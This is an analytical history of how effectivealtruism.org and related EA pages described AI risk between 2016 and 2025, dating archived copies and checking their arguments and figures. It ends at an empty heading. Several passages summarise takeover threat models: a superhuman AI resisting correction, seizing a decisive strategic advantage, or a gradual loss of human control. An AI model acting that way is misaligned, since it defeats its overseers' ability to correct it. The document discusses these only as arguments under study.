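# How effectivealtruism.org presented AI risk, 2016 to 2025

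## The website, its introductory pages and the copies that survive

Effectivealtruism.org is the main introductory website about effective altruism (EA), the project of finding the best ways to help others and acting on them. EA also refers to the community of people who take part in that project, many of whom first read about it on this site. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in Oxford, created and maintains the site. Its introductory pages present risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several problems that deserve more effort than they get, along with global poverty, pandemics and factory farming.

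The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2011. The *CEA press kit* of November 2026 lists four major focus areas for the movement: global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. According to the press kit, global health and development received more than 60% of the grant money from EA-associated organisations between 2012 and 2023. The amount of space AI gets on the website is therefore a poor guide to where the money went.

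In the questions and answers below the 2022 introductory essay, *What is effective altruism?*, CEA named its funders as Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and individual donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, also funded research on AI risk. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, its program officer for that area, said that one of its biggest grants in the area went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The 2022 essay presents the same centre as an achievement of people inspired by effective altruism. This overlap is not evidence that the foundation influenced the essay's wording.

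The website's intended audience changed over the years. Alterman's *Announcing EffectiveAltruism.org* introduced the first version, at about the time of the first EA Global conference in 2015, as a landing page for anyone interested, "from philanthropists to university students". A fuller site replaced it in August 2016. Snowden (2016) wrote in *New version of effectivealtruism.org* that it was mainly for people new to effective altruism, and that it was the first Google result for the term. By 2022 CEA had a narrower audience in mind. Clifford (2022) wrote in *Announcing a new introduction to effective altruism* that the new essay aimed for accuracy more than inspiration, and was for people who had already heard of effective altruism and wanted to understand it better, with journalists and university professors as a second audience.

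CEA redesigned the site again in May 2025, this time mainly for future "direct workers", opinion shapers and donors. *Revamped effectivealtruism.org*, CEA's account of that work, puts the average visit to the landing page at about one minute. Most visitors presumably never reach a footnote, so the position and length of a passage on AI matter as well as its content.

### The ideas behind the choice of problems

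An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. CEA's researchers explained the term in Effective Altruism Concepts (EA Concepts), a set of short encyclopedia-style entries once published on the site. Besides extinction, their entry describes a brutal totalitarian regime that never ends and a smaller disaster that wrecks industrial civilisation so badly that the survivors never rebuild it. It lists AI as a possible cause, along with asteroids, super-volcanoes and synthetic biology.

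AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, even when the systems match or exceed human ability. Dewey offered a doctored photograph of a panda as only a simple example of the difficulty. Engineers had trained an image classifier to label pictures as a human would, but someone could craft an image that made it give a label no human would. A harder part of the problem is that most of what people care about is difficult to measure, unlike money in a bank account, so a system that pursues only measurable goals will miss most of what its operators want.

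Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks today. The argument is that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that what we do today may predictably affect how their lives go. Anyone who accepts these three claims has a strong reason to care about existential risk, because an existential catastrophe would deprive every later generation of its existence or its prospects. CEA states explicitly in its press kit that effective altruism does not require longtermism and that many people in the movement reject it.

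Cause neutrality means choosing which problem to work on by comparing problems, without a prior commitment to any of them. The 2022 essay presents the idea under the heading "Truthseeking" and states that the movement's focus "could easily change". This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the essay, which is mostly about five particular problems. A translator who worked on the text for a national EA group complained in feedback posted under Clifford's announcement, "so why did I spend my time reading these examples then?"

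A three-part test connects the neutral principle to the five examples. Scale is the size of the problem, tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. The essay's worked example is pandemics. The United States was spending around $8 billion a year on preventing them and around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism. Terrorism had killed about 260,000 people worldwide since 2011, while COVID-19 had killed more than 20 million. The budgets differ by a factor of 35, but a footnote to the same passage gives a factor of 100, so the figures are best taken as rough.

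Neglectedness weighs heavily in this test, and another footnote explains why. Suppose progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the money already invested, so progress is *k* log *R* for resources *R* and a constant *k*. The next dollar then buys progress of about *k*/*R*. If two problems are equally important and one has had ten times the investment, a dollar there achieves a tenth as much. The essay offers logarithmic returns as a reasonable expectation but does not prove them for any particular cause. Returns might well follow a different pattern in a new field that first has to train its researchers.

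An issue can also stop passing the test. In its answer to a common question, CEA says that an issue that attracts enough people is no longer neglected, and that the community then widens its scope or moves on. So the case for working on AI would need revisiting as the field grew, even if the danger stayed the same.

### Dating the pages

Most of the pages are undated, and the dates in catalogues need checking. A University of Virginia catalogue and Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography both date the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to effective altruism* (2016) to 22 June 2016. But *EA Newsletter* (2016) announced on 4 August that the new site and its introduction had gone live half an hour earlier. The Centre probably dated the text in June and made it public in August. The AI-generated abstract in Stafforini's record has too little detail to establish the essay's exact wording.

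The Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) announced the EA Concepts entries on 5 December 2016, describing them as something "between a reading list, an encyclopedia, and a textbook". Its research team had spent a month or two on them. The surviving text is a later copy on another domain. The entry on existential risk has almost certainly changed since the launch, because its reading list includes CEA's profile of the long-run future, which dates from November 2017. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* recommends works from 2014 and 2016, which is consistent with the launch date but does not prove it. The EA Forum, CEA's discussion site, later reused the text in its wiki, where the entry *AI risk* has additional readings from 2019.

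The profile, *The Long-Term Future*, is still on the main site without a date. The Virginia catalogue credits it to Jess Whittlestone (2017) and gives its publication date as 16 November 2017, as does Stafforini's entry for Whittlestone. Neither record rules out later edits.

The evidence for the 2022 essay is much better. A Forum listing, *Introduction to effective altruism*, linked to it on 1 August 2022, and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages, saved a copy late the next evening. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote the final version after several others had drafted it. The present version, *Effective altruism in depth*, is undated, but it describes the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford as having worked "from 2018 to 2025", so the text dates from 2025 or later.

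The site also recommends nine *Featured articles*. One of them, by MacAskill, appeared in *The Guardian* in September 2023, so the list is no older than that. The site's menu matches the navigation that CEA introduced in May 2025, so this copy probably dates from then or later.

The EA Handbook, CEA's set of introductory course readings, is on the EA Forum, and the main site links to it. The parts of its AI section, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, were added at different times. The EA Handbook (2020) entry for Kelsey Piper's article *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* was posted on 10 November 2020. Stafforini's record of the section's further reading, under Centre for Effective Altruism (2022), is dated 14 July 2022, and the item after Piper's article is from 2023.

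| Page | Date | Copy read | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First introductory essay | 22 June 2016; public from 4 August 2016 | Catalogue records, one with an abstract | Good to within six weeks |
| EA Concepts entries | Launch on 5 December 2016 | Later copy on another domain | Launch firm; state of each entry uncertain |
| *The Long-Term Future* | 16 November 2017 | Undated page on the main site | Publication firm; later edits possible |
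| *What is effective altruism?* | 1 August 2022 | Capture of 2 August 2022, in a reproduction on another domain | Firm |
| *Effective altruism in depth* | 2025 or later | Undated page on the main site | Earliest year only |
| *Featured articles* | After September 2023, probably after May 2025 | Undated list on the main site | Inference from one title and the menu |
| Handbook section on AI | Parts from 2020, 2022 and 2023 | Undated page on the EA Forum | Firm for some parts, open for the whole |

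### Where the title "Risks from artificial intelligence" appears

"Risks from artificial intelligence" is the title of the Handbook section on the EA Forum and of the short post that opens it. Searches of effectivealtruism.org found no page with that title, and the site's long list of articles does not include one. The nearest match there is the transcript of Dewey's 2017 talk, which Dewey told the audience was not framed as "the perfect introduction" for people unfamiliar with the area. The EA Concepts entry has a similar title, with "existential" in front. People who remember reading "Risks from artificial intelligence" on the main site may have followed a link from there to the Handbook. It remains possible that CEA deleted a page with that title before anyone compiled the present list.

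### What a comparison of copies can establish

Each Wayback Machine copy, or capture, has its date and time in its address. If a sentence appears in one capture but not the next, someone changed it between the two. This method suits the introductory essay particularly well because the 2016 and 2022 texts were at the same address, so a full run of captures would show the change from one to the other.

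Comments under the announcement date one small edit to the AI passage more precisely than the captures do. The capture of 2 August 2022 describes a transformation "of similar or greater significance to the industrial revolution". On 25 August at 09:17, a reader, Oscar Delaney, pointed out that "to" should be "than". Clifford replied at 10:53 that the sentence now read differently. Captures alone would have placed the change after 2 August, whereas the comments place it within those 96 minutes and show that the reason was grammar. Delaney's quotation of the faulty phrase also matches the reproduction word for word, which is a useful check because the reproduction is on a domain with no visible connection to CEA.

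Edits to the site usually come without an explanation, so the reasons for them are guesswork. The 2022 essay ended its list of values with "collaborative spirit". CEA later replaced the list with four principles, and the passage on working together disappeared. Agnes Hasselblad, the CEA staff member who made the change, explained on the Forum that the new list was meant to match principles CEA had already published elsewhere, and that losing the paragraph was a mistake. Without that explanation, a reader comparing the two captures might have concluded that the movement was losing interest in cooperation. Hasselblad then restored the paragraph. The restored text had "a good citizen" where the present essay has "a good global citizen", so somebody has edited it since.

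Catalogue dates can also mislead. Stafforini's bibliography dates an introduction by Effective Altruism (2020) to 20 March 2020, but the abstract in that record opens with the wording of the 2022 essay. The Forum page most likely kept its original date when new text replaced the old. Relying on the record would place the 2022 wording more than two years too early.

Gaps in the copies prove even less. A second copy of the site's article list, *Articles*, has the headings "Featured articles" and "Other articles" with nothing under either. Saved copies of web pages often lack content that the original pages loaded by script, and the EA Concepts copy opens with a warning that some elements may not work without JavaScript. If the empty list were the only one that had survived, the site would seem to have recommended no reading on AI or anything else.

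## The early entries and the long-term future profile, 2016 to 2021

The site's oldest surviving account of AI risk is an entry of fewer than 200 words in Effective Altruism Concepts. It opens with the benefits of AI, which could let people flourish in ways nobody has yet imagined and might help humanity deal with other risks.

The entry's case for worry starts with the AI systems of the day, which sometimes surprised people but were mostly narrow. Its examples are excelling at Go and cutting the power use of a server facility, both of which had made headlines for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2016. If people then designed a machine that could reason about anything at least as well as a human, they might find it difficult to interfere with its functioning, and so to correct it if its behaviour did not reflect human values. The machine might use its superior intellect to gain a "decisive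 strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. If its behaviour was also incompatible with human well-being, it could pose an existential risk. According to the entry, none of this depends on the machine being conscious or bearing people any ill will.

This short statement is careful, but it leaves two claims unexplained. It gives no reason why a good reasoner would be hard to interfere with. The usual reason is that a machine can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. It also gives no reason why the machine's values would differ from ours, beyond the phrase "for some reason". Every step towards disaster is qualified with "might" or "could", and the entry gives no probability or date. A reader could not tell whether CEA's researchers thought the chance was one in ten or one in a million, or whether they were thinking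 of this century.

A reader had to look for the missing reasons in the four recommended works, all by people who already thought the problem deserved attention. The works carry quite different kinds of authority. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a philosopher's book arguing the case. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also recommends it as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, though the foundation does not endorse all of its arguments. Dewey's piece on the "superintelligence control problem" is a researcher's overview of the field, with suggested reading. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay is a funder's explanation of its own choice. Karnofsky had announced in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that the foundation planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. The fourth work is a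 list of introductory readings by Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

The entry on existential risks in general, also in Effective Altruism Concepts, is more even-handed. It calls what synthetic biology or AI might cause "mishaps", which suggests an accident more than a hostile machine, and it notes that experts are uncertain how likely existential risks are. It then gives two objections. The first is that people may have a special responsibility to those alive now that they do not have to future people. The second is that the risks may be so unlikely and so poorly understood that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. The reading list includes an encyclopedia article on the ethics of future people, supporting the first objection.

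The second objection is especially serious for AI. Scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit by counting craters, but there is no record of past machine takeovers from which to estimate a rate. The AI entry repeats neither objection. At the launch, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it had tried to give "a balanced view of important topics", and the general entry meets that standard better than the AI entry does.

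Readers who arrived by a direct link would have missed the objections, and most readers may have arrived that way. One commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism's *A new reference site* doubted that anyone would use the collection unless they were sent to a specific idea. CEA's team told another commenter that it had in mind "someone who's somewhat engaged already" more than a complete newcomer. On request, the team also added a missing argument to the page on eating animal products and fixed a confusion about expected value, but nobody in the thread brought up the AI entry.

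The EA Forum's version, *AI risk*, last edited on 8 January 2022, keeps the old paragraphs almost word for word under a new opening definition, which covers catastrophic risks as well as existential ones. The reading list changed more, dropping Krakovna's list and adding two pieces from March 2019. In one, Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo try to list all the significant sources of AI risk. The other, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, describes, among other things, a gradual loss of control in which many systems pursue measurable targets that are poor proxies for what people want. That scenario has no single machine with a decisive advantage, so the reading list no longer matched the text above it. The entry also still used "at the moment" to introduce Go and server power more than a year after OpenAI had released GPT-3, a text model that could attempt many kinds of tasks.

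### The long-term future profile

Neither of two descriptions of the 2016 introductory essay mentions AI, though both are very short. The bibliographic record under Centre for Effective Altruism has a machine-written abstract that lists three examples of causes: reducing poverty, reducing animal suffering and improving the long-term future. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EA Reading List*, from about 2018 or 2019, describes the essay as covering "some promising causes".

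The same three causes each later got a profile. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said in *CEA update, October 2017* (2017) that a research team under Max Dalton would survey recent work for the website, with an emphasis on communicating existing ideas. In a May 2018 thread about a new CEA handbook, Dalton explained that CEA had commissioned the profiles together and given them a common structure. It had not at first commissioned one on AI, biosecurity or government.

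So in late 2017, a reader looking for the site's case on AI would have found a general case for the long-term future. Whittlestone's profile, *The Long-Term Future*, starts from the longtermist premises that the future could be enormous and that people today can affect it. It adds that few people are trying to do so, and concludes that work on shaping the future has a higher expected value than work with nearer benefits. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

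The numbers are simple enough to rework. Let *p* be the chance that civilisation lasts the billion years or so until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, *q* the chance that it then settles space, and *M* the time it could last after that, which Whittlestone puts at 100 trillion years because the stars will shine for about that long. With both chances at 1%:

*p* × *q* × *M* = 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion expected years

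An endnote then multiplies one of the chances by 1.000001, which adds 10,000 years. Whittlestone allows for an overestimate of up to tenfold and puts the gain at 1,000 to 10,000 years. The comparison is with a dramatic victory today, such as ending all war, which might make the present century twice as good and so be worth about 100 years. On these figures, cutting extinction risk by one in a million is 10 to 100 times better.

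The main text refers to lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million, but the endnote mistakenly raises a 1% chance of survival by a millionth of itself, to 1.000001%, which is a change of one in a hundred million. An increase of one in a million would bring the chance to 1.0001% and add a million years. The error understates the gain by a factor of 100, which weakens the profile's own case.

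It also affects how much depends on the two guesses of 1%. The table shows both versions of the calculation, and the benchmark is 100 years.

| Chance of lasting a billion years | Chance of then settling space | Expected years | Gain by the endnote's method | Gain from a full one in a million at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million |
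| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 million | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1% | none, so at most a billion years | 10 million | 10 | 1,000 |

Whittlestone writes that changing the 1% by an order of magnitude or two would still leave an extremely impressive result. That is fair for the total but not for the comparison with ending all war, at least by the endnote's method. If both guesses are ten times too high, the advantage of reducing extinction risk disappears, and if space settlement is impossible, ending war comes out far ahead. With the slip corrected, reducing extinction risk comes out ahead in every row.

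That makes the 1% figures less of a weakness than they seem. The argument depends more on whether anyone can achieve the one-in-a-million reduction, and at what cost. The endnote acknowledges that this may be harder than it sounds, because there are many separate threats. The profile gives no cost for either side of the comparison and doesn't say how far research on AI, or on anything else, would lower the risk.

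The profile also implicitly assumes, without arguing for it, that existential risk is concentrated in the near future and then almost vanishes. In a different endnote, Whittlestone quotes Bostrom's remark that estimates of 10–20% existential risk this century are fairly typical. If the risk stayed at 10% per century, the chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, would be effectively zero. For that chance to be 1%, the average risk would have to be about one in two million per century. The 10–20% and 1% figures can both be right only if the risk falls in this way. People who worry about AI often do believe something like this, and the EA Concepts entry suggests one way it could happen, which is that AI could help against other risks.

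The size of the future population is uncertain too. The profile calculates its "trillions of future lives" over a million years from 50,000 generations of about 75 million people each. That generation size is roughly a hundredth of the number of people alive now, which may be deliberate caution or a missing factor of 100. In a later podcast interview, *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, Thorstad discusses whether such estimates should start from what the universe could hold or from conventional demographic projections. Starting from demographic projections need not lead to anything like 100 trillion years.

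### Objections in the profile, and its two mentions of AI

Much of the profile covers reasons to disagree with it. On person-affecting views, an act is good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody who already exists or will exist whatever we do. Extinction, on these views, is terrible for those who die but does no further harm, since nobody is hurt by never being born. Whittlestone replies with the non-identity problem. Government policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. A policy that ruins the climate may thus give its future victims no grounds for complaint, because they would never have existed under another policy. Many people find that conclusion absurd, which the profile offers as a reason to judge outcomes impersonally.

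How much this objection matters for AI depends on timing. If dangerous systems arrive within a few decades, most people alive today would be at risk, so a person-affecting view would lower the stakes but not remove them. The profile does not discuss this possibility.

Some people reject expected value in principle, because any tiny chance of infinite value would outweigh every other consideration, or because they prefer a more certain good to a gamble on a larger one. Whittlestone answers that risk-averse agents can end up with inconsistent preferences that others can exploit, but also cites the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends risk aversion as rational. Other people accept the principle but distrust the estimates, and their objection is the stronger one here. If a speculative calculation suggests that this cause does much more good than most, a mistake in the calculation is a likely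 explanation. The estimate should therefore move down towards the average, and further down the less evidence there is for it. The profile accepts this, but claims that its case does not rest on the numbers alone.

A last group of readers may accept all the preceding arguments and still prefer to work on today's problems, because they believe healthier and richer people will build a better future. According to the profile, that makes sense if they think there is no immediate risk of extinction, or little anyone can do about it. A reader would need to know something about AI to judge either point.

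The long-term future profile contains little about AI risk. The words "artificial intelligence" occur twice, endnotes included, while climate change is mentioned four times. The first mention of AI is in a bullet point about preventing extreme suffering, which lists worst-case outcomes from AI as an example of a problem to work on. The bullet point about extinction discusses climate change and unnamed "new technologies". The second mention is in endnote 15, where Whittlestone reports Benjamin Todd's view that prioritising AI risk may be counter-intuitive, although caring about the long term is common sense. Another endnote includes the phrase "superintelligent minds", but in a quotation from Bostrom about the good things a mature civilisation could create. The 2022 essay *What is effective altruism?* included a worked example devoted to AI alignment.

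Dalton's explanation, that CEA had not yet commissioned an AI profile, seems more likely than a deliberate choice to play down AI, since the site also hosted talks that were openly about AI. But a profile that makes the general case and hardly names AI would also fit the account of Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. He argues in a working paper that effective altruism is commonly defined by its work on global poverty, while its main aim in practice is to steer research and policy on emerging technologies, particularly AI.

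### Two conference talks on AI

Those talks covered much of what a profile would have covered. In the 2017 talk, Dewey discussed "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effects are comparable to or larger than those of the Industrial Revolution. He distinguished misalignment risks, which come from failing to solve the alignment problem, from strategic risks, which come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of such systems.

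Dewey began with strategic risks because effective altruists had historically given them less emphasis. The EA Concepts entry is consistent with this, since it describes people designing a machine and losing control of it, but not fighting over it. In Dewey's account, a country or company that expects most of the world's influence to soon pass through AI has reason to race for it, or even to start a conflict before a rival gets there. The winner might use the technology against the interests of most people. Racing also makes accidents more likely, because time and money spent on safety can't be spent on speed. The two kinds of risk are therefore connected, and even a perfect technical method for safety would not help much if none of the competitors took the time to use it.

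The talk gives some of the reasons for misalignment that the entry had left at "for some reason". Besides the difficulty of measuring what people care about, Dewey described a problem of reliability. Engineers train a system in a limited set of situations and then rely on it in others, possibly in a fast-changing world, where it may behave quite differently. Experts disagreed widely about how hard this would be to fix. Some expected the ordinary work of making AI useful to solve it along the way, others thought work should have begun "yesterday", and most were somewhere in between. Dewey called the foundation "highly uncertain" but argued for training specialists anyway, since the worst result would be a research field whose problem turned out to be easy. The foundation did not really know how to build such a field for strategic risks, or where to find people with the right mix of skills.

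Unlike the entry and the profile, the talk gives a probability and a date for AI. Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. The foundation had said "20 years" in 2016, and it fixed the year so that the date would not move back each time it repeated the estimate. The talk does not estimate how likely a disaster would be afterwards. Dewey's estimate came from conversations with AI researchers, which is weak support for a figure that determined how the foundation chose its projects.

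*Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, a 2020 talk that the site hosts, asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%. Asya Bergal, who gave the talk while at the research group AI Impacts, thought the answer mattered a great deal. If the chance was that low, fewer altruists should go into machine learning, there would be time for slow institutional reform, and a community that kept announcing imminent AI could lose people's trust before the real danger came.

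Bergal examined three grounds for doubt, the first of which was expert opinion. In a large survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, machine learning researchers gave human-level AI well over a 5% chance within 20 years, but their answers varied with the wording and were much lower when the question was about automating all jobs. Asking how far the field had already come was no more reliable. Extrapolating from those answers put human-level AI 36 years away in Grace's survey, about 140 years away among respondents with at least 20 years in the field, and 300 to 400 years away in a smaller survey by the economist Robin Hanson. Bergal explained that the veterans' 20 years included a long period of slow progress before a recent acceleration, and concluded that such surveys deserve little weight.

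The second ground was computing power. OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 11.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2018. The 2018 record run cost perhaps $10 million. If spending alone sustained that growth for four more years, the largest run would cost about 17,500 times as much, or $175 billion, close to the 1% of US national income that Bergal took as a ceiling. Cheaper hardware could offset only part of this increase, because the amount of computation a dollar could buy was growing at most threefold a year. Bergal therefore expected growth in computing power to slow, but was unsure whether AI progress would also slow, because better algorithms might compensate.

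The third was that neural networks might be the wrong method, for instance because they could not build causal models of the world or would need too much data. Bergal claimed no technical expertise on this and found the evidence insufficient either way. A more practical doubt was that investors might lose patience if, once firms had automated the easy tasks, the harder ones took longer than expected, as self-driving cars had.

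In the end Bergal declined to answer the 5% question because each new piece of evidence had moved the estimate too much. CEA had hosted a serious treatment of doubts about timing, though Bergal was not a sceptic of the danger itself. When the moderator asked whether donors should wait to fund AI safety until the timing was clearer, Bergal advised them not to.

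## The introductory essay of 2022 and its revision

CEA published its new introductory essay online on 1 August 2022, two weeks before MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States. It listed the essay among the steps EA organisations were taking because they expected much more press attention. MacAskill was about to give many podcast and newspaper interviews about longtermism, and CEA told the community to expect a jump in public discussion that month. It had hired Shakeel Hashim, a news editor at *The Economist*, as head of communications, but he would not start until September. CEA wanted the essay to inform curious visitors and give talking points to anyone who had to explain effective altruism in public. It also wanted both global health and longtermist causes to be prominent.

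The order of the five examples reflects that wish. Pandemics come first, followed by malaria nets, AI alignment, factory farming and decision-making.

Clifford said that Todd and the other drafters needed several months. They struggled to choose examples and to be engaging and concise while staying clear and defensible. A more inspiring piece might have opened with a striking story, but Clifford thought that belonged in other articles. On the day of the announcement, a reader noticed that the YouTuber Ali Abdaal had used some of the essay's examples in a summary of MacAskill's book.

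The text of 1 August was a preview. CEA asked Forum readers not to share it widely yet, for example on Twitter, because it still wanted to improve it. Clifford declared it finished on 23 August. The capture of 2 August therefore shows an essay that CEA was still editing, and some of the differences between it and later copies may just be minor edits from those three weeks.

### The argument of the AI passage

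*What is effective altruism?* begins its AI passage with the speed of progress. The computation used by leading models was doubling every three or four months. These models could hold a limited conversation, solve college-level maths problems, explain jokes, turn text into realistic images and do basic coding, none of which had been possible ten years earlier.

The footnotes are more precise and in places less impressive. The evidence for conversation is Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, which scored 72% on Google's measure of sensible and specific replies, against 86% for an average person. The evidence for maths is Google's Minerva, which answered just over half of a set of "high school math competition-level problems", which are hard but not quite what "college-level" suggests.

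The figure for computation was the weakest. It was the growth rate that OpenAI had measured up to 2018, but the 2022 essay gave it in the present tense. Bergal's 2020 talk, on the same website, had already explained why spending could not keep up that pace for long.

The essay next turns to the leading laboratories' stated goal of building AI that matches or beats people at every task. It says success is more likely than not this century, citing "various arguments and expert surveys". Bergal had found such surveys too sensitive to their wording to deserve much weight. But a better-than-even chance over 78 years is a modest claim, which could hold even if the surveys were wrong by decades.

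The essay next says that, according to "standard economic models", technological progress could accelerate dramatically once AI reaches human level. It doesn't explain the mechanism, which is roughly that new technology comes from researchers, and people take decades to raise and train. Software that could do research would multiply as fast as companies could build computers to run it, and some of its discoveries would make computers cheaper. This is why the essay compares the result to the Industrial Revolution.

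Such a transformation could bring prosperity for everyone, or it could concentrate power in "the hands of a tiny elite". In the worst case, people would lose control of the AI systems and have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs.

The tiny elite was new. The old EA Concepts entry had described a machine escaping control, but not people using an obedient machine against everyone else. The proposed remedy doesn't fully address this wider danger. The essay defines the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems keep furthering human values, and adds that solving it "requires advances in computer science". A technique that made every system do exactly what its owner wanted would prevent the loss of control but leave the elite in charge. The passage doesn't cover law, competition between laboratories or who would get to use the systems.

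The case for the worst outcome rests mostly on the comparison with chimpanzees. The comparison fairly illustrates that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one even if nobody hates it. But chimpanzees did not design humans or test them first, and the comparison does not explain why an AI system would pursue something its designers did not want. The old entry had at least marked that gap with the words "for some reason". In 2022, a newcomer had to follow one of three links to find an explanation.

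The essay also gives odds that people will build human-level AI, but not odds that such systems would then cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is the product of the two. Someone who puts the second at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both accept the whole passage.

### The count of researchers

The last part of the argument is neglectedness. Only "a couple of hundred" researchers worked on alignment, compared with tens of thousands making AI more powerful. A long footnote shows where the numbers came from.

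For the larger group, CEA started from the 87,000 people who published AI research on the preprint server arXiv in 2020. Another report had counted 155,000 people in AI research or engineering, based on their social media profiles. CEA "roughly halved" the smaller figure to 40,000, reasoning that some AI engineers do not work on new advances. That is a good reason to discount the 155,000, but less obviously a reason to halve the 87,000, who had all published research.

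CEA settled on an estimate of 300 for the smaller group. Gavin Leech had estimated 270 to 830 full-time equivalents in 2021, which CEA thought too broad. The AI Watch database listed 160 notable researchers, but many of them had published nothing on safety for over a year.

According to the footnote, the numbers could be off by a factor of about three, or by a factor of ten under some definitions. The table shows the results of raising one number and lowering the other by those factors.

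| Assumption | Making AI more powerful | Working on safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA's estimate | 40,000 | 300 | 133 |
| Threefold errors that narrow the gap | 13,333 | 900 | 15 |
| Threefold errors that widen it | 120,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Tenfold errors that narrow the gap | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1.3 |
| Tenfold errors that widen it | 400,000 | 30 | 13,333 |

Two independent errors will rarely both be at their largest and in opposite directions. Combining threefold errors on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7, which puts the ratio between 28 and 630. The claim that far more people were making AI powerful than making it safe is therefore well supported, unless the tenfold errors apply.

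A month later, a separate count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), put the field at about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. McAleese mainly estimated the staff of each organisation, so the agreement between the two counts gives the earlier one some support, though it is also a little lucky. A reader of McAleese's count complained that AI Watch left out whole organisations, including Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center, and found it strange that CEA's introduction relied on AI Watch.

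The ratio's meaning for someone choosing a career is less clear. Under the essay's rule of logarithmic returns, the value of one more researcher depends on how many already work on the same problem, and the 40,000 work on a different one. Their number matters because it affects how soon powerful systems arrive, and so how much time the 300 have to work on theirs.

### From the capture to the later copies

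Two later texts can be compared more closely. The EA Forum's copy of *What is effective altruism?* includes the corrected sentence about the Industrial Revolution, so its wording dates from the morning of 25 August 2022 or later. It was still online on 22 October 2026. The main site's current version, *Effective altruism in depth*, is taken from a copy stored on 4 November 2026.

| Point | Capture, 2 August 2022 | Forum copy, wording of 25 August 2022 or later | Main site, 4 November 2026 |
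|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Rapid progress | Why neglected issues look odd | Why neglected issues look odd |
| Computation | Doubles every three or four months | Absent | Absent |
| Conversation | "limited" | "limited" | "meaningful" |
| Maths | "college-level" | "college-level" | "Olympiad-level" |
| Jokes | Explains them | Explains them | Tells them |
| Output from text | Images | Images | Videos |
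| Coding | "basic" | "basic" | "advanced" |
| Human-level AI | More likely than not this century | Same | Same, and many forecast it within a decade |
| Worst case | "beings", chimpanzees | Same | Same |
| Longtermism | A school within EA, undefined | Defined, without "within" EA | Defined, without "within" EA |
| Alignment researchers | A couple of hundred | A couple of hundred | A few thousand |
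| Researchers making AI more powerful | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of thousands, potentially millions |
| *Superintelligence* | By Nick Bostrom, "a researcher in the effective altruism community" | No author | No author |
| Laboratories with alignment teams | DeepMind, OpenAI | DeepMind, OpenAI | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |

A student group's undated adaptation of *What is effective altruism?* helps show the order in which the changes were made. It too has the corrected sentence, so the group copied the essay on 25 August or later. The opening is already in its new place, and the computation claim and Bostrom's name are gone. But the adaptation still describes longtermism as a school of thinking "within effective altruism", and now defines it. Unless the group added the definition itself, CEA added it first and cut the word "within" later.

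No source explains any of these edits. Bergal's talk shows that the claim about computation was out of date, but it is not known whether it was removed for that reason. Bostrom's name disappeared along with other statements of membership. A footnote in the capture calls Open Philanthropy "part of the effective altruism community", while the Forum copy calls it "inspired by effective altruism". On the main site, the same phrase has since replaced "members of the community" in the description of the founders of 1DaySooner, a charity that campaigns for vaccine trials on deliberately infected volunteers. The edit to Bostrom's description therefore fits a wider pattern of weaker claims about who is in the movement, although removing the name of a book's author goes further than weakening such a claim.

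In the capture, the remark about odd issues comes near the end, where CEA concedes that the issue "might seem unusual or surprising". In the later texts it comes first and is worded more strongly: people in effective altruism often end up with issues that seem "counterintuitive, obscure or exaggerated", because neglected issues are almost by definition unconventional. Putting the remark first prepares a sceptical reader, but it proves little, because many problems are obscure for the simple reason that they are unimportant, and AI still has to pass the separate test of scale.

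The main site's version credits *Superintelligence* with preparing the way for a wave of books, reporting and documentaries that brought catastrophic AI risk "to global attention". But its opening, a few paragraphs earlier, still uses AI alignment as the example of an issue that others overlook. Both can be true, since an issue can get public attention and still get little research effort, though the opening fitted better in 2022.

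The charts in the AI passage are also gone. The capture has two, one about the Industrial Revolution and one about the numbers of researchers. In the November 2026 copy, the AI example is the only one of the five without a captioned chart.

### What readers objected to

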